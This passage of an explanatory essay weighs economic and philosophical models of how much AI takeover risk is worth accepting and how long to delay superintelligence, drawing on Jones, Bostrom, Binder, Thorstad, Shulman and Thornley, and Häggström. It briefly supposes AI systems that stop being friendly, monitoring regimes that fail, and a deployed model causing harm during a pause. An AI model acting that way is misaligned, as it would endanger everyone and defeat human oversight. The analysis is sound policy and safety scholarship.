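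This model has no growth once the AI is off, which makes shutting it down look worse than it is. When Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, the best running time for a γ just above 1 drops from 37 years to 15. He also tests a six-month pause before launching an AI that would bring 30 percent growth at a yearly risk of 1 percent, assuming the pause cuts that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises the expected value of the future only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the full tenth. The gain is then at most 3.27 percent. In his other cases, the pause lowers the expected value by around 0.4 percent.

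Houlden's original results for longer pauses are no longer good evidence against pausing. He assumed that the yearly risk would fall by 10 or 20 percent for each year of pause, and found that in many cases it was best not to pause at all. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his program had stopped at the best answer near its starting point and missed a better one further away. New code finds worthwhile pauses that the first version missed, but the old table is still in the post.

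### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk an imaginary planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. If the planner has a γ of 1.5, discounts the future by 3 percent a year and expects AI to raise growth to 30 percent, they would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, a slip for the probability 0.0028 in its table.) With log utility, the planner would accept up to 45 percent.

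They also consider extinction that is certain but comes later, for instance because an AI that starts out friendly does not stay that way. At γ = 1.5, the planner would go ahead only if people had at least 196 years before extinction. With log utility, 42 years would be enough.

The 0.28 percent limit is far below the 10 percent or more that Jones's formulas give at the same γ, mainly because the models differ on the point at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner put it at a minimum level of consumption, and their figures require people today to consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People would then already have more than 99 percent of the utility that consumption can ever give them, so they would gain almost nothing by risking their lives for more. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $17 million for an average American, which is nearly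 70 times the figure Jones takes from the value of a statistical life. Using Jones's figure in their model raises the planner's limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

I would therefore not use 0.28 percent as an estimate of how much risk is worth taking for wealth. The planner also gets no extra years of life from success, and Growiec and Prettner agree that including them would make the gamble more attractive.

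### Worth taking, and worth paying to reduce

Another of Growiec and Prettner's results at first seems to contradict their log-utility planner's tolerance for risk. The planner who would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction would also give up 87.5 percent of consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. This does not depend much on their odd value of life, because with Jones's figure the planner would still give up about 80 percent. The sacrifice is slightly less drastic than it sounds, since an economy growing by 30 percent a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years, but those years would be very hard.

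The 45 percent figure comes from comparing a risky launch with no launch, and the 87.5 percent figure comes from comparing a risky launch with a safe one, so the two are consistent.

By Jones's numbers, with 10 percent growth, a halved death rate and γ at 2, success is worth 1.41 times the status quo. At a 20 percent risk, going ahead is worth 0.8 × 1.41, or 1.13, which is 0.13 more than never building AI. Cutting the risk to 10 percent raises this to 1.27, a further gain of 0.14. Halving the risk therefore adds slightly more value than going ahead at a 20 percent risk does. The better success would be, the more each percentage point of safety is worth, so the people most enthusiastic about AI should be willing to give up the most to make it safer.

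Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year. By the same calculation, avoiding a 10 percent risk is worth $1 million per person. I wouldn't take that figure literally, because most people couldn't pay it and the value of a statistical life comes from much smaller risks, but it does suggest how much is at stake.

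He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits few people think the response was ideal.

How much people should spend to reduce the risk depends on how effective the spending is. In the main case Jones considers, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is impossible to remove, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it only to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, without counting future generations. Since the inputs are guesses, he also ran 10 million simulations with risks anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7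 percent.

If safety spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, the best amount to spend would be zero, and nobody really knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. In his slides, Jones makes the more modest suggestion that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is easy to justify.

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) finds the core conclusion "incontrovertible" but points out that Jones does not say who would do the spending. An AI company has too little reason to do it, since it would bear only a tiny part of the loss if everybody died. In his slides, Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and put the money into safety research. He also lists slowing down as a possible way to reduce the risk, but his spending model doesn't include the wealth and years of life that people would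 lose while they waited.

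## The case for waiting for better odds

People who want to wait can accept most of the case for going ahead, including that superintelligence might be worth a large risk and that never building it would be a great loss. But even if building it now is better than never building it, building it later could be better still if the risk of takeover is lower by then.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But they put the risk far above 20 percent, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could take the time to do the job properly. Their worldwide ban would therefore be temporary. They also argue, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, that monitoring would eventually fail, because researchers would find much more efficient ways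 to build AI or somebody would get round the ban. They would use the time, perhaps several decades, to develop biotechnology that makes people far more intelligent, so that future researchers have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first try.

In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo and five others wrote the proposal. The group starts from a high estimate of the danger. In its worked example, cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if development runs at full speed.

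It is less obvious that someone who puts the risk of takeover at 10 or 20 percent should wait. Whether they should depends on how fast the risk would fall and how many people would die in the meantime.

### The price of a delay

Suppose that launching now carries a 20 percent risk and launching later would carry a 10 percent risk. Suppose also that 2.5 percent of people die each year, the rate that goes with Bostrom's 40 remaining years of life. Launching now gives everyone alive today an 80 percent chance of reaching the good outcome. Launching later gives a 90 percent chance, but only to those who are still alive. The delay therefore pays if more than 0.8/0.9, or 89 percent, of today's people survive it. At 2.5 percent a year, that allows a delay of about 4.7 years. (Counting the value of the years people live while they wait adds only about two months.)

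Each further halving of the risk justifies less delay. Going from 10 to 5 percent justifies at most another 2.2 years, and going from 5 to 2.5 percent about one more. Removing the whole 20 percent risk justifies a delay of about nine years. On these assumptions, people alive today should prefer launching now with a 20 percent risk of death to a perfectly safe launch in ten years.

How long a delay is justified depends heavily on the starting risk. If that risk is 75 percent, reducing it to 10 percent justifies a delay of up to 51 years. So people who disagree about whether to wait months or decades may be using the same reasoning with different estimates of the danger.

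### The best time to launch

Bostrom goes further and calculates the best moment to launch, assuming that safety research cuts the risk by the same fraction every year. His formula uses these quantities:

- t is the number of years until launch.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the speed at which the risk falls. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. A yearly cut of 10 percent gives an r of about 0.105.
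- m₀ and m₁ are, as in the go/no-go model, the yearly death rates before launch (2.5 percent) and after a successful launch (about 0.07 percent).

After t years, the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and a fraction e^(−m₀t) of today's people are still alive. Their life expectancy, counted from today, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the share of people still alive, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

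The best t is the point at which a little more waiting gains exactly as much as it loses. Measure everything as a share of the 1,400 years, and let p be the risk at that moment. Another year of waiting removes about r × p of risk and adds a year of ordinary life, which is worth m₁. It costs m₀ × (1 − p), because a share m₀ of people die, and a launch would have saved them with probability 1 − p. Gain and loss are equal when

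p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Launching at once is best if the risk is already at or below this threshold. If it is higher, the best wait is the time it takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, another year of waiting gains about 2.2 percent and loses 2.0 percent. Waiting is only slightly better than going ahead, and the best wait is 8.1 months.

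| Yearly cut in risk | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best wait if the risk is 10% now | If 20% now | If 50% now | If 95% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

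The last three columns match Bostrom's table except in one place. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the forum version of his paper gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. The 14.3 figure is the result for the neighbouring case, a starting risk of 80 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, the threshold is 97 percent, the same as in the go/no-go model. This explains why launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model at a risk as high as 95 percent, a result that alarmed Häggström. In the basic model, this happens only when research makes no difference.

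### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

If research barely reduces the risk, there is little reason to wait, because people would die during the delay for little added safety. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is well worth it. The longest waits make sense when progress is between these extremes, and each year of research keeps bringing a worthwhile improvement for a long time.

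In Bostrom's basic model, the longest wait that can be justified for a starting risk of 20 percent is about 3.3 years, and this requires the risk to fall by roughly 24 percent a year. For a starting risk of 10 percent, the longest is about 19 months. No rate of safety progress can justify decades of delay at these levels of risk in this model.

The threshold also gives a test of whether a risk is low enough to launch. Launching at a 20 percent risk is right only if another year of research would cut the risk by less than about 9 percent, to no lower than about 18.2 percent. Launching at a 10 percent risk is right only if another year would cut it by less than about 20 percent, to no lower than 8 percent. People who agree that the risk is 20 percent and that success would bring 1,400 years of life can therefore still disagree about launching, because they expect the next year's research to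 reduce the risk by different amounts.

Gan points out that nobody has measured how fast waiting reduces the risk, and infers a rate from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of government limits and outside assessment would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Treating that regime as a 12-month pause, Gan gets a fall of 8.3 percent a month, or about 64 percent a year. At that rate, somebody who starts from a 20 percent risk should wait about two years. The estimate rests on one group's opinion, but so far there is nothing much better.

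Missing the best launch date may also make little difference. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8.1 months, which raises life expectancy by less than a year compared with launching immediately. Waiting five years gives a life expectancy only 2.4 percent lower than waiting 8.1 months, and it reduces the risk to about 12 percent.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

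If quality of life stays the same, discounting distant years favours a longer wait, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth only 33 years today, compared with 18 for the life people can expect without superintelligence. Success is then worth 1.8 times the status quo instead of 35 times, and the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching drops from 97 to 44 percent.

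If ρ is the discount rate, the threshold for launching at once becomes

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

For a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this is 15 percent at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with 18.6 percent without discounting. Bostrom then makes two more adjustments, one for a doubling in quality of life after a success and one for some risk aversion. The table shows how they change how long it is best to wait when the starting risk is 20 percent.

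| What the model includes | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| Discounting at 3% as well | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Life twice as good after success as well | launch at once | 1.9 years |
| Risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

A better life after success makes people more eager to launch, but only up to a point. The more there is to gain, the worse it is to die before the launch, and the worse it is to ruin the launch by hurrying. Even if success were infinitely good, launching at once would be right only below a risk of

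(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Even if the prize is infinite, people should wait while the risk of takeover is above a certain level. At a 3 percent discount rate, that level is about 34 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and about 7 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year. So if the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year, people should wait almost a year and a half.

A higher discount rate can also shorten the best wait. If life after success is twice as good as life before it, an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 50 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent then cuts the wait from 2.2 to 1.6 years.

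Bostrom allows for only mild risk aversion. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The curvature he uses, 0.26, rules out that coin flip, but someone with this curvature would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double the (discounted) value of the rest of their life. Many people would not, and for them the best wait would be longer.

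### How many people would die during the delay

The 2.5 percent death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It would be right if people of all ages were equally likely to die in a given year, but most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population.

This matters because the loss from waiting is the number of people who die before the launch. In the first example, where the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile until about a ninth of the people now alive have died. At 62 million deaths a year, that takes nearly 15 years instead of 4.7.

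The best wait also changes. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the basic model gives a wait of about 11 years with a constant death rate of 0.76 percent, instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The correction matters less if people discount the future and expect life to be better after success. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after success, the best wait is about 2.4 years, while under Bostrom's death rate it would be best to launch at once.

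This correction changes the case for a ten-year delay. At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, the delay can't be worthwhile for someone who starts from a 20 percent risk, even if it makes the launch completely safe. At 62 million deaths a year, about 7.6 percent of the people now alive would die during those ten years, and in the simple comparison the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 13.5 percent. That is still a terrible number of deaths, but a date like 2040 is defensible at much lower estimates of the danger than the AI Futures Project's, even without counting future generations.

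Giving extra weight to the old and the ill, as a prioritarian might, would shorten the wait again.

### Helping people who cannot wait

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that delay sacrifices the people who die in the meantime, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This is nearly true if the risk is close to 100 percent. At a 99 percent risk, launching now gives people an expected 14 more years of life in Bostrom's model, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. But the reply fails if the risk is 20 percent, because the people who die during the delay would have had an 80 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch and, on Bostrom's assumptions, living for centuries.

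Their other reply applies at any level of risk. They would speed up biomedical research, use narrow AI to help with it, and preserve the brains of people who die in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If any of this works, fewer people will be lost for good during the wait. If it saved half of those who would otherwise die, then even with Bostrom's high death rate, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would rise from eight months to between six and seven years. Saving half is a very generous assumption, particularly for brain preservation, which hardly anyone has arranged.

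Bostrom accepts this logic. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. No more people would die in those 50 years than die in ten years now. The anti-aging treatment would not need to exist yet, because people who could see it coming would already expect to live longer. But he thinks AI short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, for example through new biological weapons, and higher death rates would be a reason to launch sooner.

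### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly under controlled conditions, and perhaps use it in their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", so he would rather pause after reaching the capability, but before deploying it fully, than slow down beforehand.

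He models this with a schedule in which progress is fastest right after the system becomes available. The table shows one version of the schedule for a 20 percent risk.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
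| Very slow progress | indefinite | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

If the system were available today, the best pause in this version would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be 10.5 percent. If the system took five years to arrive and research cut the risk by 5 percent each year, the risk on arrival would be 15.5 percent and the best pause would be 9.4 months. Both results include discounting, better lives and risk aversion.

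When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to develop the system, the best choice in his model is to hurry. In the five-year case, they should get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. The risk at launch is 10.5 percent, about one percentage point higher than if they take the five years and then pause.

This advice depends heavily on the schedule. The pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years throughout his results are just the points at which he assumes progress slows. He also assumes that people who skip five years of early research get the same windfall as people who do it, but researchers who had less time to develop good tests might learn much less from the finished system.

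A pause at this stage is also safe only if the system can't do serious harm before its launch. Bostrom's model puts all the danger of AI at the moment of launch. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running the current one. A pause prevents only the first. Research done later may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated, but a late pause can't undo an earlier catastrophe.

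Gan's scenario takes its overall 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project. Development lasts 18 months at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year's pause at the start adds slightly less than 2 percent to the risk while it lasts, because the first model is still fairly weak. If the pause comes when the strongest model is already running, the same assumptions imply a risk of more than 40 percent in the first month. Tight control of that model might make the risk much lower. But anyone who doubts that people could control it has good reason to want the pause earlier, even if safety research is slower then.

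## What changes when future generations count

All the waiting times so far are based only on people alive today. On the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, the best wait is usually much longer because the loss from extinction is much greater.

The best-known version of this idea comes from the end of the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. According to the online reference article *Derek Parfit*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the second prevents all future generations from being born.

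### The price of a delay, in millions of years

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, used this idea to work out how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. He starts with an apparently overwhelming case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them means losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. With simulated minds, the figure is about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

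But the future he has in mind could last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Extinction would lose the whole of it. Bostrom therefore concludes that people who want to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point, he calculates, is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (An existential risk, in his terms, is one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so a takeover that people survived could count too.)

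Suppose the future would last a billion years, each as valuable as the next. Lowering the takeover risk of a launch from 20 to 19 percent raises the chance of getting that future from 0.80 to 0.81. A delay would cancel that gain only if it used up 1/81 of the future, or about 12 million years. The argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. If humanity would last only a million years, the same percentage point would still be worth a delay of about 12,000 years. If only people alive today count, it is worth a delay of about six months at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or 20 months at the actual death rate.

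Bostrom's recent case for speed is consistent with this. In 2003 he wrote that people who care mainly about those now alive should emphasise the speed of technological progress, since existing people have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper develops that argument.

### When humanity as a whole should launch

Even on the impersonal view, waiting is risky, because humanity might die out from some other cause before the launch. Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a minimal model from 2021 that compares this background risk with the risk of the launch.

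Let δ (delta) be the yearly background risk of extinction. As before, p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the speed at which safety research reduces it. Assume that a successful launch ends the background risk for good, and that the future after it is so large that only the chance of reaching it matters. If people launch after t years, that chance is

e^(−δt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. As in Bostrom's model, another year of waiting removes about r × p of the remaining launch risk p. The cost is now δ × (1 − p), because humanity may die out that year and lose a launch that would have succeeded. Gain and cost are equal when

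p = δ/(δ + r).

The main change from Bostrom's threshold is that the extinction rate of the species replaces the much higher death rate of individuals. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, people should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in the basic model for living people.

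| Yearly background risk of extinction | Launch risk at which to go ahead | Best wait if the launch risk is 10% now | If it is 20% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 44 years | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years | 29 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 1.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 2.5% | 19.2% | none | 5 months |

The best-known estimates of background risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* is about threats to humanity's future. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* both use them but reach very different conclusions. Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, the risk from everything except AI is about 7.4 percent a century,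 or a little under 0.08 percent a year. Starting from a 20 percent launch risk, the best wait is then about 31 years.

A much higher background risk would justify hurrying. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) said that anyone who expected extinction soon from nanotechnology might want to "try the AI wildcard as soon as possible". He also thought it better to face superintelligence before nanotechnology, since superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round. Even so, he wanted AI to arrive a little more slowly than it otherwise would. In Binder's model, launching immediately at a 20 percent risk is right only if the background risk is at least 2.6 percent a year. That would mean a more than 90 percent chance of extinction within a century from causes other than AI, which hardly anyone believes.

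A single government might want to launch AI sooner than humanity as a whole should. If it cared only about its own survival and saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would launch when the risk of AI takeover was 8.7 percent. On the 0.1 percent estimate, humanity should wait another 21 years from that point.

The model does not support never building superintelligence. If a constant background risk would otherwise continue forever, extinction is eventually certain, so even a launch with a 99 percent risk that nobody could reduce would be better than never launching. This conclusion assumes that nothing else could ever end the background risk.

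At the present death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait. Launching today with a 20 percent risk of takeover would kill about 1.6 billion people in expectation, if takeover meant extinction. About as many people alive today would therefore die because of the wait as would be saved by it, so the case for waiting has to depend on people who don't yet exist.

This result also depends on giving distant years nearly full weight. If success would make life so much better that the years before it hardly count, a discount rate has the same effect in the model as extra background risk. Adding a rate of 1 percent a year raises the launch threshold from about 1 percent to 9.4 percent and cuts the wait from 29 years to seven. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason why a person's happiness should matter less because it comes later. Economists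 use it routinely. Jones's results also change a great deal when he lowers the rate.

### Whether missing people are a loss

Many people do not think it is a loss to anyone when a happy person is never born. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes a position on which human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse. On this position, we should do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. A launch that killed everyone would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not add to the harm, so most of the case for a 29-year wait would disappear.

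Parfit spent much of his career arguing against a narrower version of this view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In a talk, he described a choice between two policies. The cheaper one would eventually lower the quality of life of future people and kill many of them. But it would change who met whom and when they had children, so those particular people would never have existed under the more expensive policy. If their lives are worth living, the cheaper policy is worse for none of them. Parfit still thought it was obviously worse, and concluded that harm to future people matters just as much when they would not otherwise have existed.

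The example is persuasive, but it doesn't establish the claim in *Astronomical Waste* that an empty future is a loss. Parfit's victims exist and suffer under one of the policies, while nobody exists to suffer after extinction. Elsewhere, Parfit allowed that we may doubt whether it would be in itself better if more people existed. Somebody can accept everything he says about the two policies and still deny that an empty future is a loss. They would still have to care about future people who lived badly after a takeover, but not about people whom extinction prevented from living.

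Anyone unsure which view is right needs a way to combine them. If they simply add up lives, the impersonal view determines the answer even when they think it unlikely to be true, because so many lives are at stake on that view. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates have to bargain. This prevents a theory from determining the answer just because more is at stake if it is true.

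In a crude version of the parliament, the two views get half the seats each, and an immediate, perfectly safe launch counts as equally good on both. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a background risk of 0.1 percent and Bostrom's high death rate for individuals, the best compromise is to wait between six and seven years. That is far less than 29 years, but about ten times the best wait if only living people count.

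### A future that may be worth less than it seems

The future might also be much less valuable than enthusiasts suppose. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a really good future is a narrow target, and that even a rich civilisation could miss it and go badly wrong morally.

If the future after a successful launch is worth only a hundredth of what it could be, the best wait in Binder's model stays the same, because the loss from extinction and the loss from a year's delay are both a hundred times smaller. A poorer future does matter when somebody weighs it against the interests of people alive today, because those interests do not shrink with it. And if people could use the extra years to work out how to hit the narrow target, they would have a further reason to wait.

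If the future has negative expected value, however, extinction would prevent more harm than good. Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that some outcomes could be bad enough to justify accepting slightly more existential risk to avoid them.

### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that their lives would be good. He objects that people who think extinction is likely should not expect many future people to exist.

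In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk R of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − R)/R, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent a century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1 percent. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. That is a lot, but far less than the trillions of lives a second in *Astronomical Waste*.

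Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If each century is more valuable than the last, the stakes rise, but for a pessimist they remain modest. He finds that the stakes could be enormous again only if humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under this hypothesis, the risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than wisdom, and it will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The stakes depend on both how soon the risk falls and how far. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is then worth 16 centuries of human life. (The paper gives 160 in one sentence, but that figure is for a later risk of 0.01 percent.) If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will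 almost certainly not survive that long.

Thorstad doubts the perils will end so soon. Ord hopes humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad says Ord gives few details of how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets, one of Musk's main reasons for wanting to reach Mars, would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 a century, and Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a few Martian colonists would stop a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth.

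Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) more seriously. As in Jones's models, richer people value safety more relative to extra consumption, so they should move workers and research from making consumer goods to making the world safer. Under certain conditions this drives the risk towards zero, and faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it is more dangerous at first. Thorstad objects that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but so far they have spent very little. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the result depends on safety research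 reducing risk exponentially, and fast enough.

A well-behaved superintelligence might end the time of perils, for instance by helping people prevent wars and stop new bioweapons. Thorstad defers this reply to his argument in a footnote, but it is the one that matters most here. If superintelligence cut the risk from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent, the expected future would grow from four centuries to about 10,000 centuries. People who would take the gamble partly because superintelligence could protect humanity already assume something like this, so they can't use Thorstad's pessimism to play down what a failed launch would destroy.

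Even if he is right that the danger never ends, it does not follow that humanity should hurry. Suppose a background risk of 20 percent a century, or about 0.22 percent a year, continues forever whatever happens with AI, and success would make life vastly better but no safer. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is still about 21 years, and longer if success would improve life only modestly. Waiting the first year carries a 0.22 percent chance of extinction, but safety research in that year cuts the launch risk by 2 percentage points.

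Thorstad's argument does weaken the claim that future people's interests far outweigh everyone else's. If the whole future is worth only a few centuries, a great gain for the eight billion people alive today is no longer negligible, and a compromise like the six or seven years above becomes easier to defend.

### What a democratic government could justify

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that future generations should matter, but that a democratic government can't base its catastrophe policy mainly on them. One reason is that many voters don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. The other is that such a policy would go too far. If extinction is astronomically bad, a government should impose extreme burdens on its citizens for even a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. The burdens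 they list include very cautious regulation of technology, which could deprive people alive now of cures and longer lives. They argue that a government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens.

Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more protection than governments provide. They propose a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If the package reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth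 $646 billion today, and about four-fifths of that goes to people already alive. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley add that a government guided by this kind of analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future, because the best measures are also the cheapest and later spending achieves much less. That is plausible for spending but less so for delaying superintelligence, which isn't in their package. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, living people do best to launch when it reaches about 6 percent, even when the calculation uses the actual number of deaths. Humanity as a whole should wait until it is below 1 percent. A gap remains even when waiting has diminishing returns. On Bostrom's schedule, where most of the safety progress comes early, living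 people would launch at 10.5 percent, but under Binder's rule they would wait until the risk fell below 5 percent.

A government could justify some of that extra waiting if its citizens wanted it. Shulman and Thornley would count what people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, just as US agencies have counted what people without disabilities would pay to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, that would fund $1.65 billion a year of projects such as refuges, where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. People's concern also seems to depend on what they have been thinking about. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, 23 percent judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. The share was 50 percent among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences,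 and 77 percent among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

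## The case that nobody may impose this risk without consent

Gambling with other people's lives can be wrong even when the gamble is good for them on average. Surgeons ask for consent before they operate, even when the operation is plainly in the patient's interest. People who apply this standard to superintelligence hold that a company may not stake everyone's life unless the people at risk agree. They do not need to show that going ahead has a low expected value or that waiting has a higher one.

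### The taxi and the lifting bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi. A canal bridge has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The passengers have a reliable estimate of the jump's risk, but nobody has one for a new model. The potential benefits and harms of a new model are also far greater. Unlike Altman, the driver asked the people who would bear the risk. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

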